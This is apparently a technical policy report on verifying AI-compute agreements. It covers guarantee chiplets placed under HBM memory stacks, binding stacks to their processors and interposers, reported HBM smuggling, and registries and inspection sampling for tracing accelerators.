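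Petrie and Aarne list "modify HBM" and "guarantee chiplet" as separate entries among seven technical options. *Guaranteeable Memory* combines the two by placing the chiplet under the stack. Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising site if makers add programmable processors to it, because it holds the workload's data and is simpler than many other parts of an accelerator. HBM is also difficult to manufacture, so a state could not easily make its own HBM that lacked these processors.

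A network card is easier to modify because data centres can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. It also already handles the traffic between servers. A modern card carries up to 100 gigabytes per second, whereas eight HBM4 stacks transfer up to 16 terabytes per second. The chiplet would therefore have access to far more evidence, but would have to handle up to 160 times as much data.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that customers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent if there is high-level support. They estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older accelerators remain useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If makers started in October 2026, accelerators with the new hardware would displace the older ones sometime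 between mid-2030 and late 2034. These estimates are for integrated hardware in general, and a chiplet under HBM would also require the memory makers to cooperate.

### A state that helped to design the chiplet

For treaty verification, Petrie and Aarne assume that a state may cheat covertly. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It might also take part in designing and manufacturing the device and introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack. In a guarantee chiplet, the equivalent might be a rare data pattern that switches off the sampling.

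Because an open design cannot rule out such a weakness, Petrie and Aarne also rely on intelligence services, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging. They argue that the system only needs to make cheating a net loss.

States would also worry that the chiplet could sabotage their AI development or leak their secrets. Petrie and Aarne warn that verification hardware could introduce unpredictable errors into a rival's AI development, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A chiplet that can copy the traffic but not change it would reduce this risk. It would still have access to a model's weights, which may be among a developer's most valuable secrets. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the checks run on the device and only a signed certificate leaves it. A state would have to be confident that the chiplet had no hidden way to send out anything else.

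### Encrypted data and work inside the processor

If the host encrypts data before writing it to memory, the chiplet records only ciphertext. Chip designers have legitimate reasons to use encryption. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* warns that attackers could observe or alter unprotected data travelling between dies.

An operator may not need new hardware either, because Petrie and Aarne suggest that GPU programs could encrypt data before each write and decrypt them after each read. They estimate the cost for NVIDIA's H100, which exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its HBM, at 75 operations per byte:

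3 × 10¹² × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.11

Encryption would thus use about 11 percent of the chip's computing capacity or power, though dedicated circuits might need less. A state that wanted to hide a training run might well accept that overhead.

Encryption would be easy to detect if the agreement prohibited it, since encrypted data would not match any declared calculation. But a ban would remove a protection against espionage. The host could instead share its encryption key with the chiplet, which could then decrypt its 1 percent sample and check that it matched the declared work.

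Data that stay inside the processor never reach the chiplet. According to d-Matrix (2025), the inference accelerator Corsair has 2 gigabytes of on-chip SRAM and uses ordinary low-power DRAM instead of HBM. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each would fill the SRAM. A chiplet under HBM stacks could not observe anything in such a system.

Large models are harder to hide this way because SRAM has low density, as the research firm SemiAnalysis notes. At 16 bits per parameter, Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters would occupy 810 gigabytes, enough to fill the SRAM of 405 such accelerators. Training would also need memory for gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. The chiplet is therefore better suited to monitoring large training runs than to finding every small model.

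### Why traffic alone says little about the workload

The volume of memory traffic is a poor measure of the amount of computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes the amount of computing as an early target for verification, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes it among the properties that hardware could report.

Multiplying the two matrices from the earlier example, each with 8,192 rows and columns, takes about 1.1 trillion operations, including additions. That is 16,384 times the roughly 67 million operations needed to add the matrices. At two bytes per number, either task moves at least 403 megabytes to read both matrices and write the result. A processor with enough on-chip memory could produce nearly the same volume of traffic in both cases.

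Addresses provide more information, since multiplying large matrices usually requires reading parts of them repeatedly. However, memory controllers reorder requests to make better use of the DRAM and also scatter the addresses. The chiplet would need the accelerator designer's address map to reconstruct the original matrices. Even then, testing a declared workload is much easier than inferring an undeclared one. An agreement should therefore require operators to explain all their memory traffic, and it should treat unexplained traffic as a possible violation.

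### Delay and heat

A chiplet that only copies passing data need not delay the data much. Petrie and Aarne also describe an interlock, a component that all data must pass through and that can block forbidden work. An interlock at the H100's HBM would have to handle far more data than one at the chip's connection to the wider network. That connection runs through PCIe, a standard link inside servers, and carries about 128 gigabytes per second, about 4 percent as much as the HBM. Processors also access HBM much more often, so even a short delay there could slow the whole workload.

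A separate die underneath the base die would use extra power because all data would have to cross it. According to ServeTheHome, the accelerator company d-Matrix puts the energy of a vertical connection between dies at 0.3 to 0.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At 2 terabytes per second, this would add:

16 × 10¹² bits/s × 0.3 to 0.4 × 10⁻¹² J/bit ≈ 5 to 6 watts per stack

The checking itself might need less power. A Blackwell accelerator uses up to 1,200 watts, so repeating 1/192 of its work at the same efficiency would take about 6 watts, or less than 1 watt for each of eight stacks. Building the checker into the base die would avoid most of the extra crossing, as well as the need to add a die to a stack that has almost no height to spare. But the checker would still produce heat at the bottom of the stack, far from the heat sink.

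### What a custom base die would change

A memory controller inside a custom base die would make the checker's work easier. The processor would send its commands to the base die over the link that the chip-design company Alphawave Semi describes, and a checker there could read them before the controller reorders them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* explains that the controller connects directly to the DRAM. The checker could therefore also schedule its own reads for a snapshot, which would collide with the host's reads in a standard stack.

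The controller would not solve the problems of encryption or on-chip data, and it could weaken the independence that makes Petrie's proposal attractive. In NVHBM, for example, NVIDIA designs both the base-die controller and the accelerator it serves. An open-source checker in that die would depend on NVIDIA's private circuits for its data unless it had its own connection to the DRAM.

Alternatively, a checker could go into a separate logic die between the memory and the processor. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary et al., 2025), by engineers at Intel and AMD, proposes connecting existing HBM to the processor through such a die, using a UCIe link. Adding the checker there would require no change to the stack, and the open standard would make the checker easier to use with different processors. But accelerator designers would first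 have to adopt the new connection.

No prototype of a guarantee chiplet for HBM appears to be public as of October 2026. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported work on a flexHEG demonstration made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the demonstration to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use. Neither tests whether a chiplet could keep up with HBM traffic.

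Other researchers hope to verify workloads without adding a trusted chip to the accelerator, a position stated in the title of the LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes one possible tool, erasing all of a system's memory and proving that nothing remains. Combined with taps on the network cables and repeated calculations, this could help inspectors confirm that the operator has declared all the work. Based on experiments with NVIDIA's H200, samdorey estimates that wiping a server unit with the newer GB200 would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours including the disks.

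## Tying a stack to its interposer, processor and package

When a base die signs a challenge, the signature proves only that that die answered. It does not identify the accelerator, because someone may have moved the stack to another package since it left the factory, and it does not prove that the right core dies sit above the base die. An agreement that traces accelerators through their memory would therefore need binding, which links a stack's identity to that of its interposer, processor or package so that inspectors can detect a swap.

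A modern accelerator has many parts to bind. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with 12 core dies on a base die. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that the B300 carries eight 12-die stacks, so eight base dies have to represent 96 core dies.

| Link | Method | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Base die to core dies | The memory maker records core-die identifiers or a DRAM fingerprint at stacking | A signed record of the stack's contents |
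| Stack to interposer | The packager measures the wires between the stack and the processor | A fingerprint to compare with later measurements |
| Stack to processor | The packager signs a pairing list, and the chips authenticate each other at start-up | A list of the parts that left the plant together, and a signed result for each start |

### Salvaged stacks

Binding would matter little if nobody could reuse a stack. *ToSHI*, a 2022 survey of security in multi-chip packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, suggested that recycled chiplets may be a minor threat because removing one takes so much effort. Memory prices seem to have since made that effort worthwhile.

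In November 2026, the news site The Information reported that smugglers were packaging HBM3E stacks with deliberately weak processors to get around American export rules. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the packages until the solder melts, pry off the stacks and sell them for about $4,000 each, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Heating can warp or crack the stacks, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes the failure rate as high. But a workshop that ruined four stacks in an eight-stack package could still sell the other four for about $16,000.

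These accounts all come from one report, which relies heavily on a smuggler and a broker. But SemiAnalysis had described the same method in April 2025, in a passage that the forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* quotes. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packager used weak, low-temperature solder to make the older HBM2E stacks easy to remove.

Ordinary accelerators should be harder to take apart because their packagers want the joints to last. But brokers also sell stacks from old NVIDIA accelerators, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). TechInsights also extracted its stack from a B300, but didn't need to remove it undamaged because it then cut the stack up for analysis.

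None of these reports describes a finished accelerator working again after one of its stacks was replaced. The more realistic danger is that salvaged stacks end up in new accelerators. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM for its next model. If a smuggled stack appeared in one of these accelerators, its pairing record would show that it had been paired with a weak processor from another company. The discarded processors would also stop responding to checks, and a chip designer whose products all did so soon after export would be easy to identify.

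### The base die and its core dies

Hardened filler already makes it very difficult to replace core dies in a finished stack. The greater risk comes before stacking, when someone could divert bare base dies and put undeclared memory on top of them. The memory maker should therefore certify a base die's key only after assembling and testing the stack.

At that point, the maker can read an identifier from each core die and sign a list containing these identifiers and the base die's public key. JEDEC's channel identities could serve as the identifiers if makers gave every core die a different number. The base die should read these numbers itself and include them in its signed answers. If a later answer contains different numbers, either the original record was wrong or the core dies are not the ones the maker enrolled.

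A dishonest maker could still copy the identifiers into other core dies. A DRAM fingerprint, taken from variation in the memory cells, would be harder to copy. Deric and Holcomb's *Know Time to Die* mentions an earlier team that used how data decays in DRAM to map the programmable chips in Amazon's cloud. So such fingerprints can distinguish machines in a working data centre, but nobody appears to have tried this with HBM. Because the measurement destroys data and depends on temperature, inspectors would probably use it only on seized or suspicious stacks.

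### Measuring a passive interposer

A passive interposer contains wiring but no transistors, so it cannot store a key or sign anything. Its identity has to come from physical variation that another chip or an instrument measures. An active interposer also contains transistors and could have its own root of trust.

Current accelerators appear to use passive interposers. The B300 uses CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging method that embeds small silicon bridges in an organic layer. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) confirms that most interposers in multi-chip packages still have fixed metal wiring.

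Deric and Holcomb showed how to get a fingerprint from interposer wiring. They used programmable chips from Xilinx, each with three dies on a passive interposer. One die sends a known pattern through a wire, and its neighbour samples the signal while shifting its clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the neighbour samples too early, it misses the change from 0 to 1. The wire's delay is the clock shift at which it misses half of these changes. On one chip, the delays averaged 673 picoseconds.

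Heat slows all the wires, so the two researchers grouped 288 wires into 144 pairs and recorded the difference in delay within each pair. To compare two readings, they added up the changes:

d = |D₁ − D₁′| + |D₂ − D₂′| + … + |D₁₄₄ − D₁₄₄′|

D and D′ are the differences for a pair in the first and second readings. Data from 20 chips gave 10,000 comparisons between readings of the same chip and 10,000 between readings of different chips. Readings of the same chip differed by 68 picoseconds on average and by at most 124 picoseconds. Readings of different chips differed by 848 picoseconds on average and by at least 686 picoseconds.

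Deric and Holcomb calculate that with a threshold of 150 picoseconds, false alarms and missed swaps would each have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Twenty chips are too few to support such an extreme figure. The published averages and spreads also imply a false-alarm rate nearer to 10⁻¹⁷, which would still be more than low enough.

A more important limitation is that the experiments compared whole devices and never replaced just one die. If someone exchanged one HBM stack, the processor and interposer would stay the same, so the fingerprint might change less than it does between two packages. Another experiment eases this concern. Sending signals through the same wires in the opposite direction produced a fingerprint only weakly related to the first. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the transistors at the ends of the wires, and a new stack would bring new transistors.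 If so, the fingerprint is less useful for identifying the interposer itself.

Temperature could cause false alarms. When the chip warmed by about 25 °C, the delays rose by 3.7 percent on average, and more in some wires than in others. Readings of the same chip then began to look like readings of different chips. A correction based on the average delay removed most of this error. However, the chip only reached about 54 °C, and an HBM base die may get much hotter. The ageing test lasted about three hours, which is too short to predict changes over years of use.

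The circuits used less than 0.4 percent of the chip's basic logic. Deric and Holcomb expect the method to work on other links whose receivers can adjust their timing, but they did not test HBM. MITRE, an American research organisation that helped to fund the work, now has a patent on this kind of measurement, according to its *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *On-Chiplet Framework for Verifying Physical Security and Integrity of Adjacent Chiplets* reports that researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute have proposed sensing electrical impedance instead.

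Optical identification would be less convenient. A packager could photograph microscopic marks on the interposer before assembly, but the finished package hides them. Vashistha and colleagues point out that acoustic microscopes cannot detect the smallest microbumps and that a thorough inspection often requires destroying the package. Inspectors could destroy only a random sample of packages.

### Bridges and organic layers

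In classic CoWoS, the stacks share an interposer, so a single interposer identity could cover the whole package. With EMIB, an accelerator with eight stacks might have eight separate bridges, and recognising one would not help identify the other seven. The packager would have to measure each link separately and use the processor, where all the links meet, as the common reference.

Bridges may become more common because full interposers are reaching their limits. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) write in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that circular interposers restrict package size. Some packages instead use an organic interposer, which has copper wires in layers of polymer. This interposer has no silicon for transistors, so its identity would have to come from its wires. The delay method should work in principle, but polymer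 expands with heat more than silicon does, and there appears to be no published test.

### Adding logic to the interposer

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues describe the best-known active design in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020). They assume that any chiplet may be malicious, so they put all the security circuits in an interposer made by a trusted factory. Every message between chiplets passes through this interposer. A monitor in front of each memory chiplet blocks requests for addresses that are not on a permitted list. The interposer also attaches the sender's identity to each request, so one chiplet cannot pretend to be another.

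Nabeel and colleagues simulated the design with 64 small processor cores and four memory chiplets. The security circuits increased power consumption by 13 percent, the area of the logic cells by 9 percent and the longest signal delay by 1 percent. The interposer did not have to be larger, because the chiplets on top determined its size.

The design has a basic weakness for tracing memory because the identity that the interposer attaches to a request belongs to a position in the package, not to the chip in that position. A replacement memory chiplet would therefore inherit the old one's identity. Nabeel and colleagues also assume that the assembly plant and the end user are honest, but under an agreement inspectors would be checking the end user. Their interposer could still be useful if it contained a device key and challenged each chiplet to prove its own identity.

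Deric and Holcomb object that an active interposer is more likely to have manufacturing defects because it must be large enough to reach every chiplet. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the transistors to a small area, which could be a bridge. For packages with a passive interposer, Vashistha and colleagues propose adding a separate programmable die as the root of trust. A trusted facility could configure this die after assembly, even if the rest of the package came from an untrusted plant.

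InterPUF goes further than Nabeel and colleagues' design because it binds each chiplet to one particular interposer. It requires an interposer with switches that can reroute signals. A PUF compares the delays of different routes, and the interposer turns the stable results into a digest, R. At the packaging plant, each chiplet calculates:

G = SHA-256(ID ‖ SIG ‖ R ‖ TAG)

ID is the chiplet's identifier, SIG is a signature or secret from its maker, TAG marks the enrolment, and ‖ joins the values. SHA-256 is a standard hash. The interposer stores G, and a secure module at the plant signs a record of the device. If someone moves the chiplet to another interposer, R changes and the chiplet can no longer reproduce G.

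At each check, the chiplet and the interposer use multi-party computation to test whether the values match without revealing their secrets to each other. Tashdid and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet. Their summary gives a figure of tens of nanoseconds, but that covers only the PUF and the hash, not the joint calculation. Either time would be short enough for a check at start-up.

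They estimate that the interposer circuits add at most 0.23 percent to area and at most 0.072 percent to power. These percentages depend on the small processors they chose for comparison, so the absolute area is more informative, at about 0.0078 square millimetres per chiplet, or 0.07 for a processor and eight stacks. They simulated only five devices and have not built one, and the design cannot work on the fixed wiring of current accelerators.

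The same three researchers had already proposed two related schemes. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) avoids a dedicated security chiplet and has an average area overhead of 3.05 percent in five test packages. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the check over several chiplets, with an area overhead starting at 0.48 percent. Both hide each maker's secrets from the packager and other makers. HBM stacks with signing logic would gain little from this protection, because a signature already proves possession of a key without revealing it.

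*Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) lists the untraceable integration of chiplets among the main threats to systems-in-package. A signed record made at the packaging plant could address that threat for standard HBM4 without a new kind of interposer.

### Pairing stacks with their processor

After the final test, the packager would have the processor and each stack sign a fresh challenge. It would then sign a pairing list containing the processor's public key and the public key and position of each of the eight stacks. The memory maker and the accelerator designer could also sign the list, so that a dishonest packager could not make one up for a nonexistent package on its own.

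The list is evidence of which parts left the plant together. To find out whether they are still together, the chips need to authenticate each other at every start:

1. The processor sends a fresh challenge to each stack, and the base die signs it.
2. Each stack sends a challenge back, and the processor signs that.
3. Each side compares the other's key with the one that the packager stored in it.
4. The processor signs a summary of the results for the inspector.

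The processor's root of trust should operate the stacks' test ports directly during this exchange, because if ordinary firmware carried the messages, an operator could redirect them to a stack in another building. Relying on the root of trust would require the inspector to trust the accelerator's designer as well as the memory maker.

The designers must also decide what happens when the check fails. A stack that did not work with any processor but its own would be worthless to salvagers. But a single error could disable an expensive accelerator, and governments would worry that a foreign company could switch off their data centres. The standard base die would also need circuits to block its fast data path. Only reporting the failure is safer, but it would not stop a company outside the agreement from using smuggled stacks with processors that do not run the check.

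### One replaced stack out of eight

Suppose an operator replaces stack 5 in a declared accelerator with stack X, a genuine stack from another package, and installs stack 5 in an undeclared accelerator.

| Method | If the operator leaves the software alone | If the operator tries to hide the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Serial list | The number of stack X appears in place of number 5 | The host reports the old number, and all eight match |
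| Signed pairing, checked with a signature from every stack | Seven keys match, and the key of stack X is not on the list | The host forwards the challenge to stack 5 in its new location, and all eight match |
| Mutual authentication at start-up | The processor reports the wrong stack in position 5 | The processor still reports the wrong stack |

As with any relay, forwarding works only while stack 5 keeps running, so if the stack broke during removal, nobody could produce its signature. If the inspector finds stack X, the pairing list for its former package shows which processor and seven other stacks to look for.

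To defeat mutual authentication, the operator would have to break the processor's root of trust or install a counterfeit base die containing stack 5's key. A wire fingerprint could expose the counterfeit because its transistors would have different delays. The change would be easier to see if inspectors compared each position separately. With Deric and Holcomb's averages, the distance in position 5 would rise twelvefold, from 68 to 848 picoseconds, while the total for all eight positions would rise only from 544 to 1,324.

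### Repairs and false alarms

When a stack fails in the field, the operator will usually have to replace the whole accelerator. If 2 percent of a site's 10,000 accelerators failed each year, 200 packages containing 1,600 stacks would leave the site. Each removal would look the same in the records as a secret sale, so inspectors would need to see the failed package or get confirmation from the company that received it.

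Repairs to the circuit board should not raise an alarm. Chinese companies have been stripping used A100 and H100 cards and rebuilding them for other servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. The HBM in these accelerators shares a package with the processor, so the two stay paired when the board is replaced. An agreement should therefore link the identities of the parts inside the package and leave out the serial numbers of the board and server. Graphics cards with separate memory chips would be harder to track this way. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes workshops that move both the processor and the memory chips to new boards.

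Smaller repairs can also alter a fingerprint. Lane repair, for example, reroutes a signal through a wire with a different delay. The inspector can read the repair record and exclude that wire, but lane repair would not explain a change across all the wires in one position.

Even rare measurement errors add up. If a site checked 80,000 stacks every day and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the expected number per year would be:

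80,000 × 365 × 0.000001 ≈ 29

Inspectors should repeat a failed measurement at another temperature before they accuse anyone. A failure caused by random noise will usually disappear, but a replaced stack will fail again.

Packaging plants would need rules for rejected products, because a package that fails its final test may contain several good stacks, which a scrap dealer could sell with valid keys. The plant should record every rejected stack and either destroy it or return it to its maker. If a plant legitimately replaces a stack, it should sign a new pairing list naming both the old stack and the new one. The processor must then accept a new key, which a cheat could exploit, so the change should require approval from both the accelerator's designer and the agreement's inspectors.

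## Enrolling stacks at the factory and checking them later

A pairing list records which stacks left the packaging plant with which processor. Inspectors also need to know how many stacks the factories made and who should have them now. That requires an official registry. Factories add each stack to it at enrolment, and later owners keep it up to date.

The procedure has eight steps, and somebody could cheat at each one. The foundry counts its base dies, enrols them at wafer test and records the scrap. The memory maker then links each good die to a finished stack, and the packager and seller record where the stack goes. Owners report every sale and move, inspectors check a sample, and finally a witness watches the stack being destroyed.

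### Registries in proposed AI agreements

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states could verify each other's accounts of AI chips. In Baker's hypothetical agreement, every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier. States report the identifier, location and specifications of each chip to an international organisation, and they also report the machines that make the chips. They may keep data-centre chips only at certain kinds of sites, such as data centres, storage sites and production plants. Inspectors choose identifiers at random from a site's list, and the operator has to produce the matching chips. Baker offers this as evidence that such accounts are feasible, not as a policy recommendation.

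Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose that inspectors compare chip identifiers with a declared inventory. They cite similar existing systems, such as the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material and the steps in American law for tracing certain prescription drugs package by package.

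A basic registry needs no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could have one in less than a year. Data-centre operators would register their chips and update the entries after each sale. But Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust", and estimate that identities based on a private key or PUF would take one to three years.

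Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included a chip location registry and six included production tracking. These registries mostly treat the accelerator as a single item. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to a memory registry by proposing a separate register of components critical for making advanced chips. HBM stacks would be obvious candidates for that register.

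### Counting base dies at the foundry

The account begins with wafers. A standard estimate for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

N ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and Samsung's base die of about 141 square millimetres, the result is 502 − 56, or 446 dies. The cutting lanes between dies and the unusable rim reduce this further, so 400 is a reasonable round number. Foundries do not appear to publish the yield (the share of dies that work) for base dies. If it is 95 percent, 10,000 wafers give:

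10,000 × 400 × 0.95 = 3,800,000 good dies

If inspectors can verify this number only to within 1 percent, 38,000 dies could disappear without their noticing. That is enough for 4,750 accelerators with eight stacks each. Smugglers reportedly charge about $4,000 for an HBM3E stack, and at that price 38,000 stacks would be worth about $152 million.

The foundry records the number of wafers, and it can print more than it declares. A hundred extra wafers would yield the missing 38,000 dies and fit in four of the 25-wafer boxes factories commonly use. To detect hidden production, Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, monitoring the factory's purchases of materials and checking everything that leaves the site. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit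 patterns.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, is optimistic about counting chips at the source and notes that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could then make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Base dies made on 12- and 4-nanometre processes come from such facilities. However, these factories also make chips for many other products, so a limit on total output does not reveal how many wafers held base dies. Inspectors would get a better count by monitoring the photomasks, the glass plates that contain the pattern of a particular design. To evade this check, a foundry would need a secret second set.

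Core dies provide another check. A memory maker would need 456,000 core dies to turn 38,000 undeclared base dies into 12-die stacks. It would have to hide those core dies too, although it could report them as scrap or as DRAM for other products.

### Enrolling at wafer test and recording the scrap

Before the manufacturer cuts up a wafer, a test machine touches each die with fine needles, supplies power and checks whether the circuits work. A base die can first report an identity during this test. The die generates its device key or derives one from its PUF, and the machine records the public half with the wafer number and the die's position.

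This first entry should be provisional until the memory maker certifies the finished stack. Thinning the wafer and bonding the dies put stress on the silicon, which could alter a PUF's pattern. The memory maker should therefore read the PUF again in the finished stack and replace the helper data if necessary.

The tester can cheat by reporting good dies as failures. If the true yield is 95 percent and the tester reports 94, 40,000 good dies out of 4 million are recorded as scrap. Yields vary, so a difference of one percentage point would not look suspicious. The memory trade has seen this kind of fraud before. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) lists the kinds of chips that dishonest suppliers sell, including overproduced, defective and recycled chips and chips with false markings or forged documents.

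Retesting the scrap would catch the false yield quickly. The tester in this example has reported 240,000 failures, of which 40,000, or one in six, are good. If inspectors retest 17 dies chosen at random, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (5/6)¹⁷ ≈ 0.95

The tester could avoid this by removing the good dies before the inspectors arrive, but then the scrap bin would contain 200,000 dies instead of 240,000. Inspectors therefore have to count the scrap as well as retest it, and then watch the factory crush it.

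A die that fails because of a fault in its memory interface can still be able to sign, so the registry should keep its public key and mark the die as scrapped. If the die later answers a challenge, inspectors will know that someone recovered it from scrap.

### Linking each die to a finished stack

The memory maker records which base die and which core dies went into each stack. It adds the stack's serial number and signs the certificate. The numbers should then balance:

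dies received = finished stacks + rejected stacks + dies in store + unexplained gap

The memory maker can cheat by building stacks that it does not report. The foundry's delivery records would reveal the missing dies, unless the foundry and the memory maker conspire or, as at Samsung, belong to the same company.

Rejected stacks are a bigger weakness than rejected dies. If 10 percent of the stacks failed after assembly, there would be 380,000 rejects, ten times the number of dies in the 1-percent gap. A stack that is too slow for NVIDIA's specification may still work well in a forbidden accelerator, so the memory maker should register every stack that can store data, whatever its speed, and let inspectors retest a sample of those it calls dead.

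*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) proposes a shared ledger for chips built from several dies. Only manufacturers may register a new type of chip. They then register each device, and the companies in the supply chain record every transfer. A blockchain makes it hard to change old entries secretly, but it does not prevent a manufacturer from entering false information or omitting an entry. A simpler registry could offer much the same protection if each factory published a daily hash of its complete list, because altering an old entry would change the hash.

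### Packaging and sale

American export law already includes a count of this kind. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets certain companies export some HBM without an individual licence. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. According to the official notice *New BIS License Type C71*, direct shipment is meant to prevent diversion.

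If the packaging site belongs to a company from outside a group of trusted countries, the site must send the finished packages back to the exporter. The exporter then checks that they contain as many HBM units as it sent. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent counts as a warning sign, and the exporter may not ship the packages to their designer until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't, it must report the quantities, the packaging site and other details to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy.

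HBM4 is too fast for this exception, which covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A standard HBM4 stack has:

2,048 GB/s ÷ 140.8 mm² ≈ 14.5 GB/s per mm²

The rule is still a useful model because it shows that a government considers such a count feasible. An agreement would need a stricter version, because a tolerance of 1 percent on 3.8 million stacks could again leave 38,000 unaccounted for, and counting units does not show whether the packager has replaced new stacks with old ones. Registered identities would expose this substitution. The packager would report the pairing list for each package and account by registered identity for every stack that it broke, returned or still had in storage.

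Even an exact count at the packaging plant would not have stopped the reported smuggling of stacks packaged with weak processors, because those packages left the plant as declared. Inspectors could have detected the smuggling only by following the packages to their buyers.

HBM has few buyers, which makes its sales easier to check. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM supply by value in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Inspectors could cover most of the market by comparing the memory makers' sales with these four companies' purchases.

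Public estimates are too coarse to replace the companies' own records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* measures HBM in dollars, which are hard to convert into a number of stacks because the price of a stack varies with its generation, capacity and the buyer's contract. Epoch AI estimates that spending on all AI-chip components was about $52 billion in 2025. That estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.3 percent to reveal a missing $152 million.

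### Keeping owners and locations up to date

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a chain of custody that ends in a "chip owner directory". The directory links each chip's identifier to its current owner, who must report when the chip changes hands or breaks. For memory, the registry can store one location per accelerator and list the accelerator's eight stacks with it, since they normally move together.

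The seller and the buyer should both sign each transfer. A reseller who diverts an accelerator would then need a false signature from the supposed buyer or a front company to pose as the buyer. An operator can also move accelerators without reporting it. Inspections should reveal this when an accelerator is missing from its declared site or turns up at another.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions a harsher remedy, in which chips that depend on renewable operating licences would stop working if inspectors did not find them at their registered locations. It also explains that tamper checks need a registry because selecting chips for inspection is feasible only if inspectors know who owns each chip.

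### What a memory registry adds

Suppose a packaging plant secretly assembles 1,000 accelerators, each with eight memory stacks, and leaves them out of the processor registry. Inspectors who have only that registry would have no reason to look for them. A memory registry would show that 8,000 stacks were delivered to the plant but are not in any pairing list. If the plant says the stacks are still in storage, inspectors can ask to see them, and if it says they broke, inspectors can ask for the pieces. The plant would need the memory maker's help to remove the discrepancy.

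The value of this second count depends on how independent it is. TSMC's records appear on both sides of the comparison, because it makes most advanced processors, packages many of them and also makes base dies for SK hynix. The number of finished stacks is more independent because it comes from the three memory makers.

Unlike a processor registry, a memory registry covers stacks that are not attached to a processor because they are on their way to the packager or have been salvaged. But it adds little beyond a cross-check for accelerators that stay intact and whose designers report honestly.

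### How many accelerators to inspect

Inspectors can't visit every accelerator, but they don't need to. The formula for a random sample of memory traffic works for accelerators too. If a share f of them is irregular, the number of random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1 percent of accelerators are irregular, the formula gives 298.1, so inspectors need 299 checks. If 0.1 percent are irregular, they need 2,995. The number of checks depends on the share of irregular accelerators and hardly at all on the total number of accelerators.

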